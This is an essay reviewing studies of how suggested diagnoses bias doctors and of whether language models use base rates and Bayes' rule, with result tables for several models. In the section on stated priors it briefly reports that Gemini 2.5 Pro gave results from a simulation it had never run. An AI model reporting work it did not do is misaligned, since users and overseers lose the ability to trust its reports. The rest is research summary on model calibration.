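*Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) tested 38 Dutch residents in internal medicine on eight written cases. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, correct in four cases and wrong in the other four, and the residents had 75 seconds to agree or disagree. They accepted about 80 percent of the correct diagnoses. Their average scores imply that they also accepted about 41 percent of the wrong ones, although the paper's discussion puts it at 52 percent.

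In a pilot study, fifteen other participants diagnosed the same cases without suggestions. They got 82 percent right on the cases that residents saw with a wrong diagnosis, which the residents rejected only 59 percent of the time. On the cases with correct suggestions, the pilot group scored 70 percent and the residents 80. The comparison is loose because agreeing with a diagnosis is a different task from producing one. Taken at face value, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points and a correct one raised it by about 10, so suggestions would do more good than harm if more than about 70 percent of them were correct.

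Van den Berge and colleagues argue that most diagnoses suggested in a hospital are probably right, so ignoring them would be a mistake. They had expected residents to become more trusting after four correct suggestions in a row and more wary after four wrong ones. The residents did neither, though four cases may be too few to learn from.

Two of the wrong suggestions were rarer diseases than the correct diagnosis: Q fever for a patient with a viral infection, and Legionnaires' disease for a patient with pneumococcal pneumonia. A resident who agreed with either may have neglected the base rate, but the study did not collect probability estimates, so there is no way to tell.

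*Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022), a Dutch experiment ten years later, found less harm. It presented six cases as referral letters from a GP. Each medical intern read two letters that gave only the main complaint, two that suggested the correct diagnosis and two that suggested a plausible wrong one, and typed in the diagnosis they thought most likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, their accuracy averaged 0.46 with no suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one. Accuracy, confidence and time did not differ significantly between the three kinds of letter.

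Interns did list fewer possible diagnoses when they were given a suggestion. They listed an average of 1.85 without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. They wrote these lists only after finishing all six cases, because Staal and colleagues worried that asking earlier would prompt the interns to reflect and weaken the suggestions' effect. The lists may therefore omit diagnoses that the interns considered but later forgot.

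The finding of no effect on accuracy is also weak evidence, because the study was small and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The main analysis had 39 interns with two cases each per condition, and individual cases went in opposite directions. For a woman with a twisted ovary, 6 of 12 interns found the diagnosis when the letter suggested it, compared with 2 of 12 who got no suggestion. For heart failure, 11 of 16 interns were right when the letter suggested the correct diagnosis, compared with all 12 who got no suggestion.

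The participants in the two experiments also had different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Van den Berge's residents had 75 seconds to say yes or no to a named disease. Staal's interns entered their own diagnosis in an empty box, with no deadline, and took about two minutes. A person who asks "Could this headache be a brain tumour?" is asking a question much more like the one given to the residents.

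### Lists of suggestions

A dozen suggested diagnoses might widen a doctor's thinking, even if a single one narrows it. Three studies by a British group had found that family doctors diagnosed more accurately when they saw a list of possible diagnoses before they began testing their own ideas. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) ran three online experiments to find out why.

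In the first study, 194 family doctors read a brief description of each of two patients, gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. For one of the patients, they then saw a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses. For both patients, they went on to read further findings that were somewhat ambiguous. Certainty in the original diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it, and doctors changed their diagnosis 50 percent of the time with the list and 47 percent without. Neither difference was significant. Across both patients, certainty fell more among doctors who saw the list with their first patient than among those who saw it with their second (1.09 points against 0.63). The list may therefore have still influenced doctors in the first group when they diagnosed their second patient without it.

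In the second experiment, Kourtidis and colleagues cut the list to 12, always showed it with the second patient, and let 248 doctors request up to seven further pieces of information, chosen to carry almost no diagnostic weight. The list did not significantly change how much information the doctors requested or how often they changed their minds. But contrary to the researchers' prediction, it made them rate the uninformative findings as slightly more supportive of their original diagnosis (5.8 out of 10, against 5.5 without the list).

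The doctors may have looked for their own answer on the list and felt reassured when they found it. To test this, the third experiment showed 248 new doctors a list without the most likely diagnosis. Across the experiments, the lists had no clear and consistent effect, and Kourtidis and colleagues leave reassurance as a possible explanation.

Initial certainty had a much stronger effect. Doctors who began more certain asked for less information, interpreted it more favourably, considered fewer alternatives and changed their diagnosis less often. Some of this may not be bias, since a doctor with good reason to be certain should change their mind less easily. The "uninformative" findings also carried some information, since they included a normal resting electrocardiogram and no blood in the stool, which are weak evidence against heart disease and bowel cancer. Doctors who started with a serious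 diagnosis became less certain by 0.4 points on average, and those who started with a harmless one became more certain by 1.2. Both changes were in the direction Bayes' rule implies, even if they were too large.

### A natural experiment in emergency departments

Studies that use written cases don't show whether any of this happens with real patients. To find out, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined the records of 108,019 emergency visits to American veterans' hospitals from 2011 to 2018 by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse writes down the reason for the visit. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in only 4.1 percent of these visits,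 although every patient had the condition.

After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested 8.8 percent of patients for an embolism when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4 percent when it didn't. When the note mentioned heart failure, the embolism tests also came 15.5 minutes later on average, and doctors more often ordered the blood test that helps to detect worsening heart failure (78 percent of visits against 71 percent).

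Testing fell by a third when the note mentioned heart failure, and the patients' outcomes don't justify that drop. The study's records include these outcomes, which the written cases lack. Within 30 days, 1.2 percent of patients whose note mentioned heart failure had a diagnosis of embolism, compared with 1.1 percent of the others. The mention therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for embolism, with a margin of error from roughly 0.8 to 1.3, and deserved almost no weight in deciding whether to test for it.

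Among patients whose note mentioned heart failure, 43 had an embolism diagnosed within 30 days, and emergency doctors had found 2 of them (5 percent) during the visit. Among patients whose note didn't mention it, they had found 231 of 1,081 (21 percent). The 5 percent figure rests on only two patients, and Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delays led to worse outcomes.

The comparison has some weak points. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure were less likely than other patients to have a fast pulse, low oxygen or chronic lung disease, and the records don't include everything a doctor sees, such as swollen legs. An embolism that nobody ever tested for would be missing from the 30-day count, so the count could leave out some of the embolisms missed because of less testing. The study relies on the assumption that a clot keeps causing symptoms until somebody finds it.

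Ly and colleagues raise another explanation that bears directly on chatbot users. Patients who tell the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably tell the doctor the same thing, so the doctor may have followed the patient's own account rather than the nurse's note. Researchers can't tell from the records which happened. If the patient was the source, the study shows patients' hypotheses steering doctors away from a dangerous alternative, in real hospitals and on a large scale.

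### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

In a Spanish experiment on anchoring in medical diagnosis, Sánchez Ordóñez, Rubio Moraga and Bermejo Velasco (2025) gave doctors written cases in which the patient suggested a serious disease. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, report that the suggestion significantly influenced the doctors' diagnoses, with a coefficient of 1.396 (p = 0.016). If that coefficient comes from a logistic regression, the usual model for a yes-or-no outcome, the suggestion multiplied the odds of the outcome by about 4.

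Martínez and Martínez accept the result but dispute calling it anchoring. Anchoring, in its original sense, occurs even when the starting value is meaningless. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues tested something closer to that in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*. The estimates of 124 doctors and trainees stayed near a figure from an earlier assessment, whatever their level of training. A patient who says "I think it's cancer" supplies a hypothesis rather than a figure. The doctor may then look for evidence that fits the hypothesis, which is confirmation bias. Both processes leave the doctor holding on to the suggested disease when the evidence points elsewhere, so we can't tell from the final diagnosis which one occurred.

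The Spanish study also had no record of what the doctors suspected before they heard the suggestion, so it couldn't show whether the suggestion changed an existing opinion or shaped the opinion from the start. This matters because the remedies differ. Martínez and Martínez argue that another reference point or a short delay may be enough to counter anchoring, while confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for evidence against the favoured diagnosis.

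Their proposed experiment varies two things independently. One is the cue, which is either neutral ("you are the 47th patient today") or a diagnosis that the patient suggests. The other is timing, since doctors write down their own hypotheses either before or after they receive the cue. That makes four groups:

| | Hypotheses before the cue | Hypotheses after the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral cue** | Can a meaningless detail shift an opinion already formed? | Can it shape an opinion as it forms? |
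| **Patient suggests a diagnosis** | Does the doctor abandon or reinterpret an existing opinion? | Does the suggestion set the direction from the start? |

Martínez and Martínez say that comparing the two neutral groups would isolate pure anchoring. They say that comparing the two suggestion groups would show whether a meaningful cue works differently once a doctor has formed an opinion. They also recommend a control group that receives no cue. This group is more important than they imply, because without it the neutral comparison shows only whether timing matters and can miss an anchor that has the same effect at both times.

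The design has two other problems. The number 47 can pull a doctor's probability estimate towards 47 percent but can't affect whether they diagnose pneumonia, so the neutral groups are informative only if the doctors give probabilities as well as diagnoses. Asking doctors to write down a hypothesis may also make them cling to it, which could reduce the effect of a patient's suggestion.

Martínez and Martínez therefore want researchers to record how doctors reach a diagnosis as well as which one they choose. They count it as direct evidence of confirmation bias if doctors mostly order tests that could support the patient's suggestion and skip those that could rule out alternatives. By that standard, the emergency doctors in the veterans' hospitals showed confirmation bias, since they ordered more tests for heart failure and fewer for embolism, although Ly and colleagues describe the behaviour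 as anchoring. But a doctor whose only mistake was to raise the probability of heart failure too far, and who then chose tests sensibly, would order the same ones. Test orders are better evidence than a final diagnosis, but they don't show which of these errors a doctor made.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used the time students spent on cases to test how irrelevant findings bias diagnosis. They gave 58 medical students 12 cases, some of which contained a striking but irrelevant finding at the beginning or the end. Students should spend less time per word on a case if such a finding makes them stop thinking too early, and more if it makes them weigh two competing hypotheses. The researchers concluded that the students stopped too early. Staal's interns, by contrast, took slightly longer when the letter contained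 a suggestion (134 to 140 seconds, against 120), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Using these methods on language models

Comparing the same case with and without a suggestion is a method that transfers well to language models. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* tested ChatGPT on 42 cases from five bias experiments on 265 residents. Other researchers have tested GPT-4 on the scenarios from Morgan's survey.

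In some ways, models are easier to study than doctors. A doctor can't forget a suggestion after reading it, and the list in Kourtidis's first experiment may also have affected how doctors judged the next patient. A researcher can give a model the same case with and without the suggestion, in separate conversations that it can't remember between. This provides the baseline that the Spanish study lacked and makes all four of Martínez and Martínez's groups easy to run. The simulated consultations of Manoranjan and colleagues, in which the model ranks its diagnoses before the patient insists on one, correspond to the group that forms an opinion before hearing a suggestion. The headache user, who says "tumour" in the opening message, corresponds to the group that hears the suggestion first. Researchers can also study test ordering in models, by letting a model request results one at a time and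 recording its requests.

However, asking one model ten thousand times is like asking one doctor ten thousand times, and it provides little evidence about other models. It also can't make up for a small set of cases. The results in Staal's six cases went in different directions, and repeating those cases would only make their average more precise.

The famous problems are also unreliable tests of language models. The Harvard question and its answer appear in textbooks, papers and web pages, so a model may answer "2 percent" because it has seen the solution. Researchers need to use new numbers and unfamiliar wording. They also need to test whether rewording problems into natural frequencies, which helps people, helps models.

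Measures of how long doctors take have no clear equivalent for language models. Training influences the length of a model's chain of reasoning, and nobody has shown that a short chain means the same thing as a quick diagnosis by a student. The explanations for doctors' errors may not apply to models either. A tired doctor may stop at the first plausible answer, and a doctor who fears missing a cancer may deliberately exaggerate its probability. A model may give the same wrong answer for different reasons, so a remedy that works for doctors may not work for models.

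Researchers who study models mostly lack the kind of outcome data that Ly and colleagues had. In tests that use written cases, the experimenter decides which disease each patient has and how often the suggestion is wrong, usually half the time. A model that resists suggestions may score well on such a test but do worse with real users if most of their suspicions are correct, or better if hardly any are. To find out how often users' suspicions are correct, researchers would have to link conversations to later diagnoses, including for people who never went to a doctor.

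## Can language models use a base rate they are given?

The simplest test for base rate neglect in a language model is a problem that states the base rate, because a wrong answer then can't be due to missing information about the rate. Economists have given people problems like this for decades, and their experiments gave researchers an early way to compare people with ChatGPT.

### Balls from a bingo cage

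An experimenter fills two bingo cages with red and blue balls in different proportions and picks one cage at random, with odds that everybody knows. The experimenter then draws a few balls from it, returning each one before drawing the next, and the participant has to say which cage they came from.

Suppose that two thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B are red, and that the experimenter picks cage A one time in three. Getting four red balls in six draws is about 1.4 times as likely with A as with B, so someone who ignored the prior would choose A. But the prior odds of 1 to 2 bring the probability of A down to 41 percent, so B is the better answer.

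Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed four experiments of this kind on 382 people and gave the same tasks to three generations of ChatGPT. They measured decision efficiency, the chance of choosing the right cage divided by a perfect Bayesian's chance. Efficiency was 96 percent for people, 75 percent for GPT-3.5, 93 percent for GPT-4 and 99 percent for GPT-4o.

All three models wrote out their reasoning, so the researchers could see where the errors came from. GPT-3.5 ignored the prior. GPT-4 generally used Bayes' rule but made algebra mistakes, and GPT-4o made far fewer. In a smaller trial, o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, came close to 100 percent.

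Efficiency is a lenient measure, because it depends only on which cage the participant thinks is more likely. Two people who put the headache user's chance of a tumour at 40 percent and 0.5 percent would both bet against a tumour, and both would be fully efficient. The people in these experiments scored 96 percent, although only about half of them reasoned in a roughly Bayesian way. Mu and colleagues found, however, that GPT-4o's underlying probabilities were nearly Bayesian.

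### Checking a model against its own prior

When a question states no base rate, researchers can check a model against its own prior, as Atwell and colleagues did in BASIL. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure based on this idea, called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

In one of their examples, the model reads a remark about literature followed by "My favourite author is". The researchers record how probable it makes "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words, which gives the prior odds. In a separate conversation, the text also mentions that the speaker prefers reading social observers, which gives the posterior odds. In others, the text names the author first, and the researchers record how probable the model makes the phrase about social observers. That gives the likelihoods. Each pair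 of authors then yields two numbers:

expected update = log of the likelihood ratio

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds

The coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and context. It was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Across the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. None of the models had been post-trained, and none reasoned before answering.

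The coefficient is only an indirect test for base rate neglect. If a model gives its prior a weight of *w*, the formula from earlier becomes:

observed update = log of the likelihood ratio + (*w* − 1) × log prior odds

The last term is zero when *w* is 1. When *w* is below 1, it pushes every update towards whichever author started out less likely. This usually lowers the correlation, but many other errors lower it too.

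A correlation also doesn't measure how far the model moves. A model that always moved half as far as the evidence warranted would still score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also measured the slope, which was below 1 in every model and typically between 0.3 and 0.5. The models updated too little on the evidence, which is conservatism rather than base rate neglect. The researchers suspect that the wording is partly responsible, since the phrases used as evidence were much less likely pieces of text than the authors' names.

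Following Bayes' rule more closely may not improve a model's answers. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that some ways of presenting evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to trigger a learned rule of thumb, which often did better than exact Bayesian computation. They infer that the models' probabilities do not match the world, so applying Bayes' rule to them exactly can still give a poor answer.

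### Stated priors and exact answers

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) is more negative, concluding that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs within a conversation. The paper tests models in invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six experiments for telling them apart. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class, the statistics of every experiment and the results so far, and the model has to state the posterior probabilities. Because the proteins don't exist, no model could have seen the answers in training.

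Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.6, Phi-4 and two versions of Gemma 4 answered without reasoning, and all five were far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. When the models also chose which experiments to run, their final probability for the true class was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent's. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. A chatbot with the same weakness could correctly tell the headache user that a tumour isn't the most likely explanation but still badly misjudge the probability of a tumour.

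When Filbry and colleagues switched on reasoning in the three models that allowed it, all three came close to the exact posterior without tools, and the larger Gemma 4 matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. Tools mattered only in a harder version of the problem with no exact solution. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but reported results from one it had never run. It solved the problem once it could execute code.

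Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities are consistent with each other. If a model gives 60 percent to one outcome and 50 percent to the only alternative, anyone who treats those figures as fair prices pays 1.10 for two bets that together return 1. The researchers looked for such guaranteed losses in forecasts of real events by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers were inconsistent more than half of the time for nearly every model and probability rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma. A person who asks in one chat whether a headache is a tumour, and in another whether it is something harmless, might therefore get two answers that can't both be right.

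GPT-5 did well on rules of this kind in a comparison with people. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) had the model make a set of political judgments that people had already made. They checked that the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, that "A and B" was never more probable than A or B alone, and that "A or B" was never less probable than either. GPT-5 followed the first rule almost perfectly. It sometimes rated "A and B" as more probable than one of the two events, or "A or B" as less probable than one of them, but it never made either error with both events at once. People sometimes rated "A and B" as more probable than both. None of these rules involves a base rate, so following them doesn't show that a model uses one.

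### Why the results seem to conflict

Mu and colleagues found that GPT-4o follows Bayes' rule almost perfectly, Imran and colleagues found that larger models follow it better, and Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violate it. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked the models to do. Imran and colleagues measured whether updates rise and fall with the evidence, while Filbry and colleagues measured how far the models were from the exact answer. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Imran and colleagues also took the prior, likelihood and posterior from separate conversations, and even much stronger models contradict themselves from one conversation to another.

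Reasoning makes a larger difference. GPT-4o worked through the bingo problems in writing, whereas the models that failed on the invented proteins had room only for their answer. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast in newer models. Its problems list past cases with known outcomes and ask about a new case. In the easiest version, the cases have no features, so the model only has to read the base rate off 50 records. In the hardest, each case has five yes-or-no features, and the probability depends on how many are present.

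The model states a probability and, in separate prompts, chooses an action under nine different trade-offs between the two kinds of mistake. Sun and colleagues can then divide the cost of its choices into two parts:

total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the loss from acting on the model's stated probability instead of the correct one. The optimisation residual is the loss from choosing an action that doesn't follow from the stated probability.

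With no features or only one, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all made perfect decisions when they reasoned first. With five features, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors, mainly because their probabilities were wrong. But the prompt didn't specify how the features combined, and the errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers using a different assumption about how they did.

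Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made poor choices even in the simplest problems. When the researchers told it the probability, its choice was consistent with that figure only 87 to 90 percent of the time. A model can therefore have the right number for the headache user's risk and still give advice about a scan that doesn't follow from it.

### Numbers next to a vivid description

The kind of evidence also matters. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) first gave 15 models textbook-style problems that supplied every number, and the best models did better than people. They then adapted the experiment about engineers and lawyers. In their version, Jason is one of 100 professors, of whom either 75 or 25 teach computer science and the rest teach humanities. The model reads a description of him and has to give the probability that he teaches computer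 science.

By Bayes' rule, the odds should be nine times as high in the first case as in the second. The table lists the average answers for an uninformative description and for one that fits a computer scientist, with the base-rate weight *w* that they imply. The figures for people come from the original experiment and later replications, which used base rates of 70 and 30 percent.

| | Uninformative: answer at high / low base rate, % | *w* | Fits a computer scientist: answer at high / low base rate, % | *w* |
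|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 / 25 | 1.0 | 78 / 74 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 75 / 25 | 1.0 | 82 / 79 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75 / 25 | 1.0 | 76 / 65 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71 / 27 | 0.84 | 89 / 76 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large | 75 / 50 | 0.50 | 84 / 77 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 / 25 | 1.0 | 88 / 83 | 0.19 |
| People | 63 / 43 | 0.48 | 81 / 67 | 0.41 |

When the description contained nothing useful, most of the models correctly repeated the base rate, which people did less well. But nearly all of the models used the base rate less than people did when the description was vivid. GPT-4o, which was 99 percent efficient with the bingo cages, answered 74 percent at the low base rate and 78 percent at the high one. To be consistent with its first answer, the second should have been 96 percent.

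None of the six models had a built-in reasoning mode, and the prompt didn't ask for a calculation. When Li and Rui changed "indicate" to "compute", or "probability" to "posterior probability", the models could work through Bayes' rule step by step, and the bias could disappear. GPT-4o evidently had the necessary skill in both experiments, but the vivid description didn't prompt it to use it.

Counting correct answers can hide how much a model underweights the base rate. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked older models ten classic questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and the earlier Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. One of the ten came from the experiment about engineers and lawyers, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the base rate less than half its proper weight in Li and Rui's version of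 that experiment. The model may have recognised the famous wording, or the descriptions in the two versions may have differed too much for a fair comparison.

### Too much weight on the base rate

Some models make the opposite mistake. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. One version of the prompt gave the share of AI-written texts in the study as about 20 percent, and another gave it as 80 percent. Those shares are odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, so the odds that AI wrote any given text should be 16 times as high in the second version, however well the model recognises AI writing.

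Laubrock tested six models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the higher base rate multiplied the odds by between 1.2 and 4, which is too little. After post-training, it multiplied them by between 39 and about 56,000 in five of the models (Qwen3, OLMo 2, Apertus 1.5 and two sizes of Gemma 3). In OLMo 3 Think, it multiplied them by about 3.4, which is still too little.

The base models gave the base rate between 0.06 and 0.5 times its proper weight (*w*), and those five post-trained models gave it between 1.3 and 3.9 times. With a weight of 1.3, the lowest of these, a model would put the headache user's probability of a tumour at about 1 in 1,600 after the report of pain on waking, when the correct figure is 1 in 200, and so would be too quick to reassure people.

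The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Post-training made the models' odds more extreme in response to both the texts and the base rate, so only part of the increase may be specific to the base rate. The size also depended heavily on the wording. When the sentence named the human share first, the factor for the smaller Gemma fell from about 42,000 to 270. With that wording, OLMo 2 still overshot, but post-training no longer increased the influence of the base rate relative to the texts.

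The models also had no chance to reason, because Laubrock read their answers from the probabilities of the next word and switched off reasoning where a model had it. The results therefore describe how small models answer without reasoning, and a larger model that works through the problem may behave quite differently. Still, they mean that simply making a model give more weight to base rates could lead it to give them too much.

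### Using a base rate and condemning it

How a model responds to a base rate can also depend on whom the base rate concerns. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by repeating experiments that Cao and colleagues had run on people in 2019. They asked the models for numerical answers in a fixed format that left no room for written reasoning.

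In the first study, the model is told that a man and a woman work at a hospital, and that one is a doctor and the other a nurse. It estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, is told that one of the two recently performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so that the researchers can calculate what its second estimate should have been. Claude's first estimate was typically 67 percent and GPT-4o's was 73 percent. Both models then adjusted their estimates in the right direction and ended near the calculated figure. Vitali and Banaji consider this Bayesian reasoning about as good as people's.

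However, this result is weak evidence about how models use base rates, because in at least 99 percent of trials they estimated that exactly 0 percent of nurses perform surgery. If no nurses perform surgery, whoever performed it must be the doctor, whatever the starting estimate.

In the second study, each model answered a similar question about a pilot and a flight attendant, then some unrelated trivia questions. It then read about Person X, who learns that a man and a woman both performed surgery and concludes that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The model rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, while GPT-4o's were 2 on every scale and Claude's were 1. In a preliminary study with imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who thought the man and woman were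 equally likely to be a doctor. GPT-4o gave 14 and 15 cents.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models condemn a person for the kind of reasoning they have just used themselves. That charge fits people better than it fits the models. Many people think that some nurses perform surgery, so for them the base rate is relevant and Person X's conclusion is reasonable. But the models had estimated in the first study that only doctors perform surgery. If so, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and Person X is wrong, which makes the models' low ratings for accuracy consistent with their own estimates.

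The severity of the moral ratings is harder to explain this way. Claude gave the lowest possible score for fairness and justness every time. Both models also rated claims about butchers as harshly as claims about higher-status jobs, whereas people were more lenient about butchers.

### A stated base rate is also a hint

Including a base rate in a prompt signals that the number matters. Most of these tests also ask for a probability, and many provide the likelihoods, so that only the calculation is left. Li and Rui suspect that models learn from mathematics exercises in their training to recognise this layout and follow the usual steps. That would explain why changing one word in the question about Jason could make such a difference. When Li and Rui left out the base rate, GPT-4o judged by resemblance, even when it was told to use Bayes' rule and acknowledged the rule. It calculated only when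 the instructions became explicit enough, and it recalled the base rates unreliably.

A user who asks "Could this headache be a brain tumour?" gives no percentage and doesn't request one. The natural reply is a few paragraphs about symptoms, which a model can write without taking into account how rare brain tumours are. The same model might correctly calculate 0.5 percent if the prompt included the base rate of 1 in 1,000. To test whether the model uses the base rate unprompted, a researcher has to leave it out and change something that should affect it, such as whether the user is under or over 50. Two messages that differ only in the user's age group should get noticeably different estimates.

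## Do models supply the right base rate when none is given?

The most direct way to test whether a model can supply a missing base rate is to describe a patient, ask how probable a disease is, and compare the answer with published research.

### Asking for the probability

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, tested this with GPT-4, one of the best models at the time. They used the five cases from Morgan's survey of 553 American practitioners and ran each one 100 times, because the model's answers vary. The table shows GPT-4's median answers for the four realistic cases, with the evidence-based figures in parentheses. The error columns show the average distance from the right answer in percentage points, first for GPT-4 and then for the practitioners.

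| Disease | Before the test, % | Error | After a positive result, % | Error | After a negative result, % | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72 (25–42) | 39.5 / 47.3 | 95 (46–65) | 38.5 / 38.4 | 25 (10–19) | 10.7 / 39.5 |
| Breast cancer | 1 (0.2–0.3) | 1.2 / 8.3 | 8 (3–9) | 4.4 / 47.5 | 0.2 (under 0.05) | 0.2 / 11.2 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 3 (1–4) | 1.3 / 11.8 | 69 (2–11) | 56.5 / 56.2 | 5 (0.4–3) | 4.0 / 8.6 |
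| Urinary tract infection | 26 (0–1) | 26.2 / 32.2 | 90 (0–8) | 87.8 / 62.2 | 5 (0–0.1) | 7.3 / 11.8 |

GPT-4's estimates had a smaller average error than the practitioners' in every case, both before the test and after a negative result. Part of this advantage is just consistency, because one model asked 100 times varies less than 553 people, as you would expect. For the urinary infection, the practitioners' median of 20 percent was closer to the truth than GPT-4's 26 percent, but their answers varied so widely that their average error was larger.

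GPT-4 appears to do best on breast cancer, but its answers of 1, 8 and 0.2 percent match the figures in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's mammogram problem. It may have been recalling that problem rather than estimating this patient's risk, which was 0.2 to 0.3 percent before the test.

GPT-4 supplied a good base rate for cardiac ischaemia but hardly seemed to use it. A positive stress test has a likelihood ratio of 2.0 to 2.7, so it should have raised the probability of ischaemia from 3 percent to between 6 and 8 percent. GPT-4's estimate after the positive test was 69 percent. Ignoring the base rate completely would give 67 to 73 percent, although greatly overrating the test could also produce 69 percent.

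Some practitioners noticed that the urinary case was not an infection, although the question described it as one. GPT-4 did not notice, and Rodman and colleagues think it probably accepted the diagnosis in the question. The fifth case was an abstract question that stated a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, and GPT-4 almost always gave the correct answer of 2 percent.

### The probability of a word

Real hospital records are a harder test than short written cases. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 660 patients at an American medical centre. Doctors had reviewed the charts and found that 43 percent of the patients had sepsis, 16 percent an arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) and 11 percent heart failure. The researchers gave two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, each patient's age, vital signs and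 blood results, converted to text.

They obtained probabilities in two ways. One was to ask the model how likely the disease was. The other was to ask whether the patient had it, with A for yes and B for no, and to use the scores that the model assigns to each letter as a possible next word:

P(yes) = e^(score of A) ÷ [e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)]

The result is the probability of a letter, though it looks like a pretest probability. Nothing in the calculation ties it to how many patients have the disease. In this study, it fell between 32.3 and 33.7 percent for every patient and disease.

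The probabilities the models stated in words were mostly worse. Gao and colleagues grouped patients with similar estimates and compared each group's estimate with the share who had the disease. Mistral's average gap was 27 percentage points for sepsis, 43 for arrhythmia and 59 for heart failure. Llama's were 28, 25 and 77 points. Only 11 percent of the patients had heart failure, so Llama's 77-point gap must come mainly from large overestimates.

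When the researchers added the patient's sex to the text, Llama's gap for heart failure fell from 77 points to 1. A patient's sex isn't nearly informative enough to explain that drop. A model can also get a gap of 1 point by giving every patient a probability of about 11 percent, so a small gap doesn't show that the model can tell patients apart.

Gao and colleagues separately tested whether the estimates were higher for patients who had the disease than for those who didn't. In random pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, the stated probabilities were higher for the patient with the disease about 51 percent of the time and the letter probabilities about 50 percent, no better than chance. This failure is separate from base rate neglect, because correcting the base rate would multiply every patient's odds by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

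The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage because they were not given the prevalence of each disease in this group, and they had little basis for estimating that 43 percent of the patients had sepsis. A conventional classifier did better, but it had been trained on patients from the same group. Both language models are also several generations old.

Next-word probabilities carry some information about diagnoses. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) measured how predictable the name of each proposed diagnosis was to a small model given the case. In about nine out of ten lists that contained the correct diagnosis, its name was more predictable than the average wrong one, but not reliably more predictable than the best-scoring wrong one. They caution that the length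 and familiarity of a disease's name also affect its score, and a name can be familiar because people often write about the disease, even if few people have it.

### Judging by resemblance

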